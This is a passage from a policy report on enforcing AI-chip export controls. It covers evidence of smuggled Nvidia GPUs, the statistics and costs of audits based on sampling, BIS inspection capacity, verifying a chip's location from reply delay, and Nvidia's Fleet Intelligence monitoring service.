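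Investigators have also found restricted chips in other public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese tax invoices list 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers that one company sold for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices included the server model, but it wasn't clear which Nvidia chips were inside.

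### Lava's scan of exposed GPU monitors

Serial numbers appear in paperwork only if someone chooses to write them down, but Lava, an Israeli security firm, found GPU servers publishing identifiers by accident. Many operators run Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a program that reports each GPU's exact model, UUID, temperature, workload and errors to the operator's monitoring system. If an operator leaves it open to the internet, anyone can read this data without a password.

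On 22 October 2026, Lava reported 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that 374 of them were Blackwell GPUs, including 32 B300s. Another 1,316 were RTX 4090 or 4090D gaming cards, which most proposed registries would not cover.

Lava warned that the scan didn't show that anyone had broken export rules. It also warned that an internet address doesn't establish where a chip is, because a proxy or VPN can route traffic through China from a server elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* likewise reports that Lava couldn't pinpoint the chips' physical location.

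The published counts also differ. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports four scans between March and May 2026 that found more than 12,000 unique GPUs worldwide, including 1,967 in China. The October count for China is more than twice as high, although the two accounts describe the size of the worldwide sample in almost the same terms. Lava may have scanned again or classified the addresses differently, but neither account says so.

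The scan can't be used to estimate the total number of restricted chips in China, whichever count is right. It found only GPUs whose operators had left the program exposed, and careful smugglers are unlikely to do that. A server can also send false output, because the chip doesn't sign the program's reports.

But even a small scan could be useful to a registry that stores UUIDs. Staff could look up the 32 B300s in seconds. If an entry placed one of them in Tokyo, they would have a conflict to investigate, and if a UUID had no entry, they could ask Nvidia which module it belonged to. They would need to ask the holder as well as the network company. Help Net Security reports that when Lava traced 71 exposed exporters to the US cloud company Voltage Park, the company confirmed that its customers had installed all of them.

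## Physical audits and sample sizes

Paperwork and internet scans can suggest that a chip has moved, but someone has to inspect the site to confirm it. In an audit, inspectors check that registered chips are where the registry lists them and that any chips they find are registered. They can't examine every chip in a country with a million of them, so they examine a sample. The sample size depends on how much diversion they want to be able to detect.

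### The steps of an audit

An audit of one site could work like this:

1. The authority draws the chips at random from the registry, without consulting the holder.
2. It announces the visit at short notice and shows the holder the list of chips only when the inspector arrives.
3. The inspector finds each chip, scans its label and has the chip sign a message with its device key.
4. The inspector records the identifiers, the time and each chip's position, and files the photographs and signed messages with the entry.
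5. Staff investigate every mismatch, then correct the entry or open a case.

The list should stay secret until the visit, because a holder who has sent 2,000 chips abroad could otherwise bring back only the ten on the list. The inspector needs the signed message because a replica can carry a convincing label, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. During the same visit, the inspector can look for signs of tampering and compare the chips with the data centre's reports of its computing use, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests.

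BIS has struggled both to record results and to follow up mismatches. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined end-use checks, the visits BIS makes to foreign buyers of American goods. It covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 157 checks, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of those but found nothing for seven others, not even the inspector's trip report.

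Follow-up was also inconsistent. Seven of the 38 checks with an unfavourable result had no investigative lead. When BIS can't complete a check, staff are supposed to add the company to an internal watch list within days, but they took 706 days in one case and never added 15 other companies. A chip registry's software could prevent some of these lapses by keeping each audit open until the inspector has attached the signed messages and staff have explained every mismatch.

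### Checking in both directions

Sampling registry entries can't reveal unregistered chips, so the inspector also has to number the racks and sockets, choose some at random and look up their chips in the registry. If the Johor site had 2,000 registered chips and 200 unregistered ones, a random sample of 30 would include at least one unregistered chip 94 per cent of the time. The inspector should also include storerooms and unopened crates, and should choose the sockets personally, since a guide from the company could steer the visit towards registered equipment.

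Checks that start from the hardware work only in buildings that inspectors can enter. If the 200 chips are in an undeclared warehouse, no sample from the data centre will include them. Treaty proposals therefore add challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a site that another hasn't declared. Scher and colleagues propose then gathering the chips in monitored facilities and at first giving inspectors continuous physical access to them.

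*How to Catch a GPU* argues that if a treaty tracked all new chips from the factory onwards, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only when the treaty began. That would make the search more manageable, but only if no chips escaped tracking later. With an export registry, inspectors would have to keep searching because smugglers continue to buy chips.

### How many chips to inspect

CNAS gives a formula for the number of random inspections needed to detect diversion. Let S be the number of chips in the registry, N the number of those that smugglers have diverted, and p the confidence the authority wants. A chip drawn at random is still in its recorded place with probability 1 − N/S. If the inspector draws n chips, the probability that all of them are in place, so that the inspector misses the smuggling, is

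(1 − N/S)ⁿ

The authority wants this probability to be no more than 1 − p. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

For a million chips, 10,000 diverted and 90 per cent confidence, this is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229 inspections.

| Chips in the registry | Diverted chips | Inspections for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,300 |
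| 20 million | 100,000 | 460 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 46,000 |

The number of inspections needed depends almost entirely on the share of chips that smugglers have taken. Finding 10,000 diverted chips among 20 million, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock of AI chips, therefore takes 20 times as many inspections as finding them among one million.

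Here, "90 per cent confidence" means that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of the million chips, 229 inspections would find at least one missing nine times in ten. A clean result doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody is smuggling, and it is weak evidence against smaller schemes. CNAS wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but its sample would have only an 11 per cent chance of including any of 500 missing chips. For a 90 per cent chance, inspectors would have to check about 4,600 chips.

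The formula also assumes that the inspector always recognises a diverted chip. If false paperwork or a good replica fools inspectors half the time, only half of the diverted chips count as detectable, and the required number of inspections doubles to about 460. If inspectors read only labels and smugglers replace every diverted chip with a labelled replica, no number of inspections is enough.

### The CNAS programme and its cost

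CNAS wanted 90 per cent confidence for any six-month period, which would require about 460 inspections a year for a million chips. Every two weeks BIS would draw about 18 chips and notify their owners. To save money, owners could post the chips to one of 30 regional offices of the US Commercial Service, the government's export-promotion agency. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering, examine the postal receipts and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily ban the owner from receiving US exports.

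The full version, as costed in 2023, would have had these annual expenses:

| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at $300,000 each, including overheads | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners | $0.12 million |
| 100 spare chips at $40,000, spread over five years | $0.8 million |
| 500 inspections at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10.92 million |

Nearly all of this cost is fixed, so extra inspections are cheap. For 20 million chips, BIS would need about 9,200 inspections a year, and the total would rise to only $12.7 million. CNAS also says a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million. That estimate doesn't cover using the full capacity, since 30,000 inspections at $200 each would bring the total to $16.8 million.

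According to CNAS, removing chips for inspection would interrupt data centres very little. It estimates that 5 per cent of chips fail each year, so technicians already replace about 100 of every 2,000, and the inspection programme would remove one more.

### Posting a chip from a rack

The postal option suited 2023 hardware fairly well, because technicians can easily remove a single H100 module. But in a GB300 NVL72 rack, the GPUs are liquid-cooled and mounted four to a tray. To send in one GPU, a technician would normally disconnect the tray from the cooling system and remove it, which takes four GPUs out of service and can interrupt a job running on all 72. A whole tray is also much too heavy to mail for the $50 that CNAS allowed for a single GPU.

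Spares would cost more too. The value of the servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case implies a price of about $68,000 per chip, so a four-GPU tray would cost about $270,000. CNAS budgeted for 100 spare chips, but inspecting 100 chips could require 100 spare trays if each chip was in a different tray. The trays would cost about $5.4 million a year over five years, instead of $0.8 million.

The postal option has a weakness even for single chips. CNAS relies on a deadline too short for a smuggler to bring a chip back from China or Russia without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. But if smugglers had diverted 10,000 of a million chips, a draw of 229 would include only about two of theirs. They could fly those two chips from Shenzhen to Bangkok, and a chip that arrived on time would pass. A postmark from the right country also wouldn't prove which building the chip came from.

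On-site inspection, which CNAS itself calls the "gold standard", is therefore better for racks. The inspector can ask the holder to run a signed identity check on the chosen GPU without removing it from its tray. Postal checks could still be useful for small owners of single cards if the deadline is a day or less.

### What innocent errors do to the test

So far, every missing chip has been a sign of smuggling, but innocent errors cause mismatches too. Suppose 5 per cent of a million entries are wrong for innocent reasons, and smugglers have also taken 10,000 chips. Some of those chips will have had wrong entries already, so the total share of mismatches is

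0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

In 229 inspections, the inspectors would expect to find about 14 mismatches, including about two diversions. Without any smuggling, they would expect 11 or 12, and that number commonly varies by three by chance. They could therefore hardly tell from a count of 14 whether any chips had been smuggled.

Inspectors could try to separate the two situations by measuring the mismatch rate more precisely. Let a be the rate without smuggling and b the rate with it. Suppose the authority accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants a 90 per cent chance of noticing real smuggling. Using the normal approximation, it needs

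n = [(1.645√(a(1 − a)) + 1.282√(b(1 − b))) / (b − a)]²

inspections. With a at 0.05 and b at 0.0595, that is roughly 4,900, or 21 times the original sample. The inspectors would then expect about 245 mismatches without smuggling and 292 with it, and would raise the alarm above 270.

| Entries wrong for innocent reasons | Mismatches in 229 inspections, no smuggling | Mismatches with 10,000 chips diverted | Inspections needed to tell the difference by rate |
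|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 1,200 |
| 2.5% | 6 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 11 | 14 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 23 | 25 | 9,800 |

Even 4,900 inspections would be enough only if the authority already knew that the innocent error rate was exactly 5 per cent. If the rate were 6 per cent, inspectors would find about 294 mismatches without any smuggling and raise a false alarm. In practice the innocent error rate is unknown and would change over time, so the mismatch rate alone is a poor test for smuggling.

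A better approach is to investigate every mismatch. With 229 inspections, staff would have about 14 to investigate. If they could use outside evidence to establish what happened to each chip, the original sample would again give 90 per cent confidence.

Investigating every mismatch takes more work in a larger registry. Among 20 million chips, the 4,600 inspections needed to detect the diversion of 10,000 chips would give staff about 230 mismatches to resolve every six months, and only about two would be diversions. Reducing innocent errors would help as much as hiring investigators. If regular checks cut the innocent error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, staff would have only about 117 mismatches to resolve.

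### Chips hidden together

The formula holds even if smugglers keep all their diverted chips in one building, because inspectors draw entries from the registry and each missing chip's entry is as likely to be drawn as any other. However, the way inspectors group their visits does affect it.

In the earlier example, 500 companies have 2,000 chips each, and five of them have sent all their chips to China. If the authority draws 229 chips from the whole registry, inspectors will have to visit about 184 companies and will have a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. To save on travel, the authority might instead choose 23 companies and have inspectors check ten chips at each. That makes 230 chips, but the chance of visiting any of the five falls to 21 per cent. Checking nine more chips at the same company adds little when either all of its chips are there or none are.

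The authority should therefore draw individual chips first and plan the travel afterwards. This stays affordable because an inspector could check several chips on each visit to a large data centre. With 9,200 inspections a year across 20 million chips, a site with 200,000 chips would receive about 92. Most of the travel would be to small companies.

### Sampling by risk

CNAS suggested inspecting trusted firms less often and riskier buyers more often. This can save a lot of work if the authority judges the risks correctly. Suppose it classes 100,000 of a million chips as high-risk, perhaps because their owners are new companies with no data centre of their own. If 9,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips are in this group, 9 per cent of the group is missing, and inspecting 25 of its chips at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

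But the authority may be wrong about which companies are high-risk. If all 10,000 diverted chips belong to companies it trusts, inspections of the high-risk group will never find them. The authority could carry out 25 of its 229 inspections in the high-risk group and the other 204 among everyone else, which would still give it an almost 90 per cent chance of finding a missing chip in that case. If it carried out 200 inspections in the high-risk group and only 29 among the rest, that chance would fall to 28 per cent. Exempting trusted firms altogether would also let smugglers know which companies to use.

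BIS chooses its end-use checks by risk, but not systematically. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks. Most didn't mention using the agency's targeting guidelines, and one wasn't familiar with them. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and kept no record of why they picked one shipment over another.

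Officials also can't use targeted checks to estimate how common diversion is. BIS rated 38 of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks unfavourable and couldn't complete another 94. Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for checking defence exports, rated under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials picked many of these buyers because they looked suspicious, so the rate among all buyers is probably much lower. To learn its overall error rate, a chip authority would need some purely random inspections, and it should publish their results separately.

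### Refused access

When a company refuses to let an inspector check a chip, the authority should keep that chip in the sample and treat it as a mismatch until someone produces it. If smugglers always refused and inspectors always replaced the refused chips with others, the final sample would contain only honest companies' chips.

BIS can punish a company it can't check without proving wrongdoing. JD Supra explains that BIS can put a foreign company on its Unverified List when factors outside the US government's control prevent it from confirming that the company is legitimate. The exporter then can't use licence exceptions and needs a signed statement from the buyer for every shipment, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. If the check is still incomplete 60 days after the listing because the host government is blocking it, BIS starts proceedings to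 put the company on the stricter Entity List.

BIS has used the Unverified List sparingly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that none of the 29 incomplete Russia and Belarus checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from 2023 did. One company in Hong Kong had ignored the request for a check and had no premises there. The inspecting officer recommended listing it, but staff never nominated it, which supervisors blamed on turnover.

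Some operators refuse inspections for innocent reasons. A cloud provider may have promised a customer that nobody will touch the servers during a training run, or a host government may object to American officials inspecting its companies. A registry could agree access terms with the operator when it opens an entry, for instance that an inspector may see any chip within 48 hours, at an hour the operator chooses, which would make a second refusal much harder to excuse.

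### Keeping auditors independent

CNAS proposed that nine Asian and Middle Eastern governments, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, run their own checks on buyers, with training from BIS. Their inspectors wouldn't need visas or long flights. But they can have conflicts of interest, because a government that wants foreign companies to build data centres may be reluctant to report that a data centre is empty.

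BIS could deal with this by re-inspecting a random sample of the chips that local inspectors had passed. The formula for detecting smuggling also applies here. If 5 per cent of the passes were false, 45 re-inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The second inspector should go soon after the first, before the holder has time to return a missing chip or claim that it was sold after the first inspection.

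The authority should also divide the work among its own staff, so that the person who draws the sample doesn't carry out the inspection or approve the result. BIS supervisors approve the final rating of each end-use check, but staff sometimes sent them only the trip report, without photographs, emails or shipping documents. Supervisors who see only the inspector's summary have little basis for questioning it.

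### How many inspections BIS could carry out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were on goods that had already shipped. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, so only some would have involved AI chips. Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, did about 88 per cent of the checks.

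There are very few of these officers. An older Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page lists nine posts, with one in Singapore and none elsewhere in South-East Asia. Axios (2025) reported a plan to increase their number from 12 to 30. In February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had been working with only 11, and noted that Congress had raised the agency's budget by 23 per cent for 2026.

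By July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was asking Congress for money to raise the number of overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Some of the 25 may be newly funded posts that BIS had not yet filled. He also wanted to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and said that its staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. According to Mondaq, the agency requested $450 million in total, compared with $235 million the year before.

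If 11 or 12 officers did 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks, each did about 140 in the year. At that rate, the 9,200 inspections needed for 20 million chips would occupy 66 officers full-time if each inspection required a separate visit. Kessler asked for 65 officers, who would also have to check aircraft parts, machine tools and much else. Fewer officers would be needed in practice, because one visit to a large data centre can cover many chips and BIS wouldn't need to send officers abroad to inspect chips in the United States. If 5 million of the chips were abroad, BIS would need about 2,300 inspections a year for them, still more than all the checks it did in 2025.

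Funding is a smaller obstacle than staffing. Assistant Secretary David Peters (2026) told Congress that BIS's enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025. At 2023 prices, the CNAS programme for 20 million chips would cost about 15 per cent of that, though on-site visits would cost more than postal checks.

BIS has not worked out how many checks it needs. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General criticised it for checking less than 1 per cent of exported items and recommended that it determine how many high-risk shipments to check. BIS refused, saying that the number depended on changing priorities and officers' access, and that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. It also objected that most US exports are outside its authority.

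BIS is right that the percentage means little, since a random sample of 229 chips from a million, or about 0.02 per cent, can detect a large diversion. Its worry about rushing is also reasonable, because a hurried inspector might read only the labels. But a target for chips needn't be arbitrary, because the formula gives the number of inspections once BIS decides how many diverted chips it wants to be able to detect and with what confidence.

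## Remote checks of identity and location

BIS completed only 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, whereas a server could contact every running chip once a day. A remote check uses attestation to establish which chip is responding and measures the response time to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. Inspectors could then concentrate on the chips that don't respond.

### How travel time limits distance

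GPS is more precise, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Systems based on mobile phone masts or Wi-Fi are also open to manipulation, and usually require an antenna. IAPS therefore favours measuring delay, which works like this:

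1. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Signals on the internet travel at no more than about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so for a reply that takes t milliseconds

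greatest distance = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks module 1652-0981, the replacement for the failed chip in Johor, about 25 kilometres away. The signed reply arrives after 12 milliseconds, so the module is at most 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. Hainan, the closest large part of China, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. So the module isn't in China, but it could be in any of several other countries.

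| Reply arrives after | Greatest distance from Singapore | Places the check can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Johor, Singapore |
| 5 ms | 500 km | The same, plus Kuala Lumpur |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | The same, plus Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | The same, plus Bangkok and Hainan |

The limit is loose because distance accounts for little of the delay. A signal needs a quarter of a millisecond to reach Johor and return. The other 11.75 milliseconds come from indirect cables, queues in routers and the time the chip takes to sign, and each of those milliseconds adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The landmark can't safely subtract a typical allowance for these delays, because a holder with a faster connection could then keep the chip farther away than the calculated limit. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, a private optical line without other people's traffic.

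A holder can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows, so a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away. If one check takes 25 milliseconds, the landmark should try again and keep the fastest result. Using several landmarks narrows the possible location, since the chip must be within the distance limit from each one. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and other conditions.

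This is precise enough to show that a chip in Johor isn't in China. Doing the same for a chip in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would be much harder because a landmark there would need to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds. A fast reply to the wrong landmark is much stronger evidence. If a server in Shanghai received a valid reply in three milliseconds, the chip that signed it would have to be within 300 kilometres of Shanghai.

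IAPS says a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about what the CNAS inspection programme would cost for 20 million chips. The estimates may differ partly because showing that chips are outside China takes fewer landmarks than locating them near every large data centre. An authority could also rent existing servers, such as the Google cloud servers used in a demonstration with Nvidia H100s.

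### What a check changes in an entry

A successful check confirms some fields of a registry entry and provides no information about others.

| Field | After a successful check |
|---|---|
| Identifier and model | Confirmed by the chip's signature and certificate |
| Location | Consistent with the recorded site, within the distance limit |
| Status | Confirmed as working |
| Last seen | Changed to the date of the check |
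| Owner, holder and user | Unchanged and unconfirmed |

"Last seen" should be a separate field from "last verified", so that an official can tell a signed reply from an inspector's visit. The registry should also store the measured delay and the landmark's name. If the Johor module usually responds in 12 milliseconds and starts responding in 18, someone may have moved it, or the network operator may have changed the route. Staff should ask before they edit the location.

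A chip's signed reply is the same whoever owns or uses it, so the registry shouldn't treat even daily replies as confirmation of the recorded owner or user.

Remote checks can also help find stolen chips. When a phone connects, mobile networks compare its identity number with a list of stolen phones and refuse service if they find a match. A registry could similarly compare the identity of each chip that answers a remote check with a list of missing chips.

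Another technique could detect the removal of a single module. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering about a system in which neighbouring machines regularly contact each other, so if someone removes one, the others detect its absence. The system checks only that the machines are together, so a smuggler could move the whole group undetected. For a registry, this method would be better suited to checking which modules are in a rack than to locating the rack.

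### When a chip stops answering

A chip that stops responding to remote checks may be broken, in storage, disconnected from the network or in China. The lack of a response isn't enough to determine which, but the pattern of missed responses often helps.

| Pattern | Likely innocent cause | Why it could be diversion |
|---|---|---|
| One chip in a server stops answering | A fault or a repair | Someone has removed a working module |
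| A whole rack stops at once | Maintenance, a move or a power cut | Someone has taken the rack |
| Every chip at a site stops | A network fault or insolvency | The holder has emptied the building |
| Chips never answer after delivery | The site is waiting for electricity | The chips went abroad in their boxes |

The last pattern matters because prosecutors in the Super Micro case say servers went to China soon after delivery. A system that began monitoring each chip only after its first reply would never have detected that those servers were missing. Monitoring should therefore start when the buyer confirms delivery.

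On any given day, many chips would not respond to a remote check for reasons other than smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about 4.4 per cent of CoreWeave's GPUs were waiting for power at the end of 2025. If that share applied to a registry of a million chips, 44,000 would not respond because they had no power. If another 50,000 failed each year and each was offline for six weeks, about 6,000 more would be offline at any one time. The registry would then have about 50,000 unresponsive chips even if none had been smuggled.

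Now suppose smugglers divert 10,000 chips and all of those go silent too. One silent chip in six is then a diverted one, compared with one in 100 in the whole registry. Using the formula for random inspections, inspectors need

n = ln(0.1) / ln(5/6) ≈ 13

visits to silent chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, instead of 229 visits to chips drawn from the whole registry. The saving depends on smugglers being unable to fake replies. If they could, inspectors who visited only silent chips would miss them entirely, so the authority should keep some purely random inspections.

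### How long an entry stays valid

A registry needs a fixed rule for chips that stop responding to checks, or staff will make exceptions for companies they know. If it checks chips weekly, it could use the periods below. They are illustrative, because nobody has published figures on how long AI chips stay offline for legitimate reasons.

| Time since last contact | Status of the entry | What follows |
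|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | In service | Nothing, unless many chips stop together |
| 31 to 60 days | Silent | The software asks the holder for a reason and a return date |
| 61 to 90 days | Unconfirmed | The holder reconnects the chip, shows it to an inspector or names the repair depot that has it |
| More than 90 days | Missing, if nobody has produced it | Staff question the last holder and add the chip to the missing list |

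The entry stays open at every stage. Even at 90 days, the response under this rule would come well within the six-month period that CNAS wanted its inspections to cover.

Thirty days allows for about four missed weekly checks. Suppose an honest chip has a one in 1,000 chance of missing any check. In a registry of a million chips, about 1,000 would miss each week's check, but almost none would miss four in a row if the misses were independent. Often they won't be, because a broken link at one site can block the same chips every week. Faulty chips would also stop responding, at a rate of about 960 a week if 50,000 broke each year. If operators didn't report one in five of these, the software would have to send queries about roughly 190 chips a week.

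Staff should act faster when many chips stop responding at once. A site with 2,000 chips and a 5 per cent annual failure rate loses about two a week to faults. If 72 stop responding on one night, staff should call the operator the next morning. The cause may be a planned move, which the holder should have reported anyway.

Chips in storage need their own rule, because a smuggler could otherwise claim that every stolen chip was in storage. A holder could declare a chip as stored for up to six months, and inspectors could switch on a random sample during that time. Chips on isolated networks, such as those in some government laboratories, would also need visits. Their operators could carry signed reports out on a drive, but these would establish only the chips' identity, not their location, because a report carried by hand can't be timed the way a network reply can.

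### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres, is the closest thing to a widely used remote check. Nvidia described it in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026.

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. It records the GPUs' power use, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory use and errors, according to Nvidia (2026). It also records the server's drivers and its processor, disk and network use. The agent can't change the server's settings, and customers can read its source code to see what it collects.

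The agent sends this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the customer views it on a dashboard. Nvidia also gathers anonymous data about faults across all users to help predict failures. But Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. These accounts don't make clear which Nvidia employees, if any, can see where a particular customer's chips are.

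The service also uses attestation. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent obtains signed measurements of a GPU's firmware and settings. An Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It monitors Hopper chips but does not attest them, although they have device keys. A registry that relied on the service would therefore receive no signed evidence about the H100 in Johor or the H100s and H200s in the Super Micro indictment.

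It is less clear how the service determines location. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which represent sites. According to Nvidia's documentation, the customer's agent supplies the zone's name, and the machine appears as "Unassigned" if the agent sends none. The label is therefore the customer's own declaration and doesn't verify where the machine is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could also estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia had not formally confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. TechInformed adds that the estimate would identify the country, about as accurately as other internet-based location services.

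### From an option to a requirement

An optional service is a poor way to catch smugglers, because they can decline to install it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had begun requiring South-East Asian companies to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official cloud partners, who get preferred access to chips. Enrolment was still voluntary elsewhere.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States. In its statement, Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers "to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This suggests that BIS would see the data during an audit, and Nvidia doesn't mention a continuous feed. Nvidia also said that it would keep inspecting customers' sites.

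Nvidia announced the rule without giving a start date or explaining how location would be checked during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties would apply.

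Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. The total includes chips from Google, Amazon and others that the software doesn't support, but even if Nvidia had made only half of them, the software would cover about 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips. xAI's Colossus cluster alone has twice as many GPUs as the 100,000 Nvidia cites.

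The new requirement could greatly raise coverage but would still leave out most chips. Epoch AI's category of smaller and unknown owners contains 3.36 million chips, about a sixth of the total. The category probably includes most neoclouds outside the United States, but it also includes American neoclouds, laboratories and private companies, so the requirement would cover only some of these chips.

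Coverage also depends on which chips a neocloud enrols. Suppose a company buys 4,000 GPUs, installs the agent on servers with 3,000 of them and sends the other 1,000 to China. The dashboard would show 3,000 working GPUs. To notice the missing 1,000, someone would have to compare the dashboard with the serial numbers of every GPU the company bought. Nvidia may be able to do this for its direct customers, but sales through server makers and distributors would be harder to trace. A registry would provide a complete list of the chips that should appear on the dashboard.

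### Security, privacy and spoofing

The Chinese government and some of Nvidia's customers worry that chips that can report their location might also contain hidden controls. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. A delay check needs none of these features. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface". He said geofencing, which disables or restricts chips outside an approved area, could create new vulnerabilities. Whoever controlled the shutdown mechanism might misuse it, or an intruder might gain access to it.

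Burga's distinction is sound, but he understates the risk of monitoring software. Lava's scan found thousands of GPUs whose operators had left a read-only monitoring program open to the internet. A registry could reduce this risk by collecting only the signed reply, the delay and the date. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including data on workload and power use that someone might use to infer how busy a company's customers are.

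IAPS says delay checks would not allow invasive monitoring, because they let owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. This argument is convincing for a voluntary scheme, but less so when a company must enrol to buy chips. A registry's rules should therefore limit who can see the results. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also call for safeguards on how outsiders obtain and use such information.

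Spoofing is a harder problem. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that designs security hardware for chips, warned in Semiconductor Engineering that a private data centre could impersonate the landmarks, so that a chip's measurements would wrongly show it was close to them. He proposes authenticating the landmarks as well as the chip. The delay method then depends on secret keys, which laboratory attacks might extract. IAPS accepts that moderately or highly capable adversaries could manipulate the results, but thinks that combining the checks with a registry would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most groups other than governments. This seems plausible for a smuggler with thousands of chips, who would have to defeat the check for each one. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat is a government, so inspections would need to support the remote checks.

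Mike Borza of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, objected in the same article that location tracking would require radio equipment, large amounts of software and up-to-date maps of wireless signals, and that people could still defeat it easily. His criticism applies mainly to chips that listen for nearby transmitters, since delay checks use the data centre's existing network connection.

The public test results are too limited to show how reliable the checks would be. The H100 demonstration that Transformer reported in 2025 showed the method can work with existing chips and rented servers. Nvidia showed its own software to customers privately. Tee and Happel's 2026 experiment tested whether fingerprints could identify 24 GPUs, but did not measure how well delay could locate them. Nobody appears to have published the share of honest chips that would fail a location check, or the share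 of moved chips that would pass.

Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking requirements burdensome and asked Congress in July 2025 for a full review of technical feasibility before it made tracking compulsory. Some critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that a software version could be ready in as little as six months. Both sides could be right, since software may be enough to catch ordinary smugglers while better protection against laboratory attacks has to wait for new hardware.

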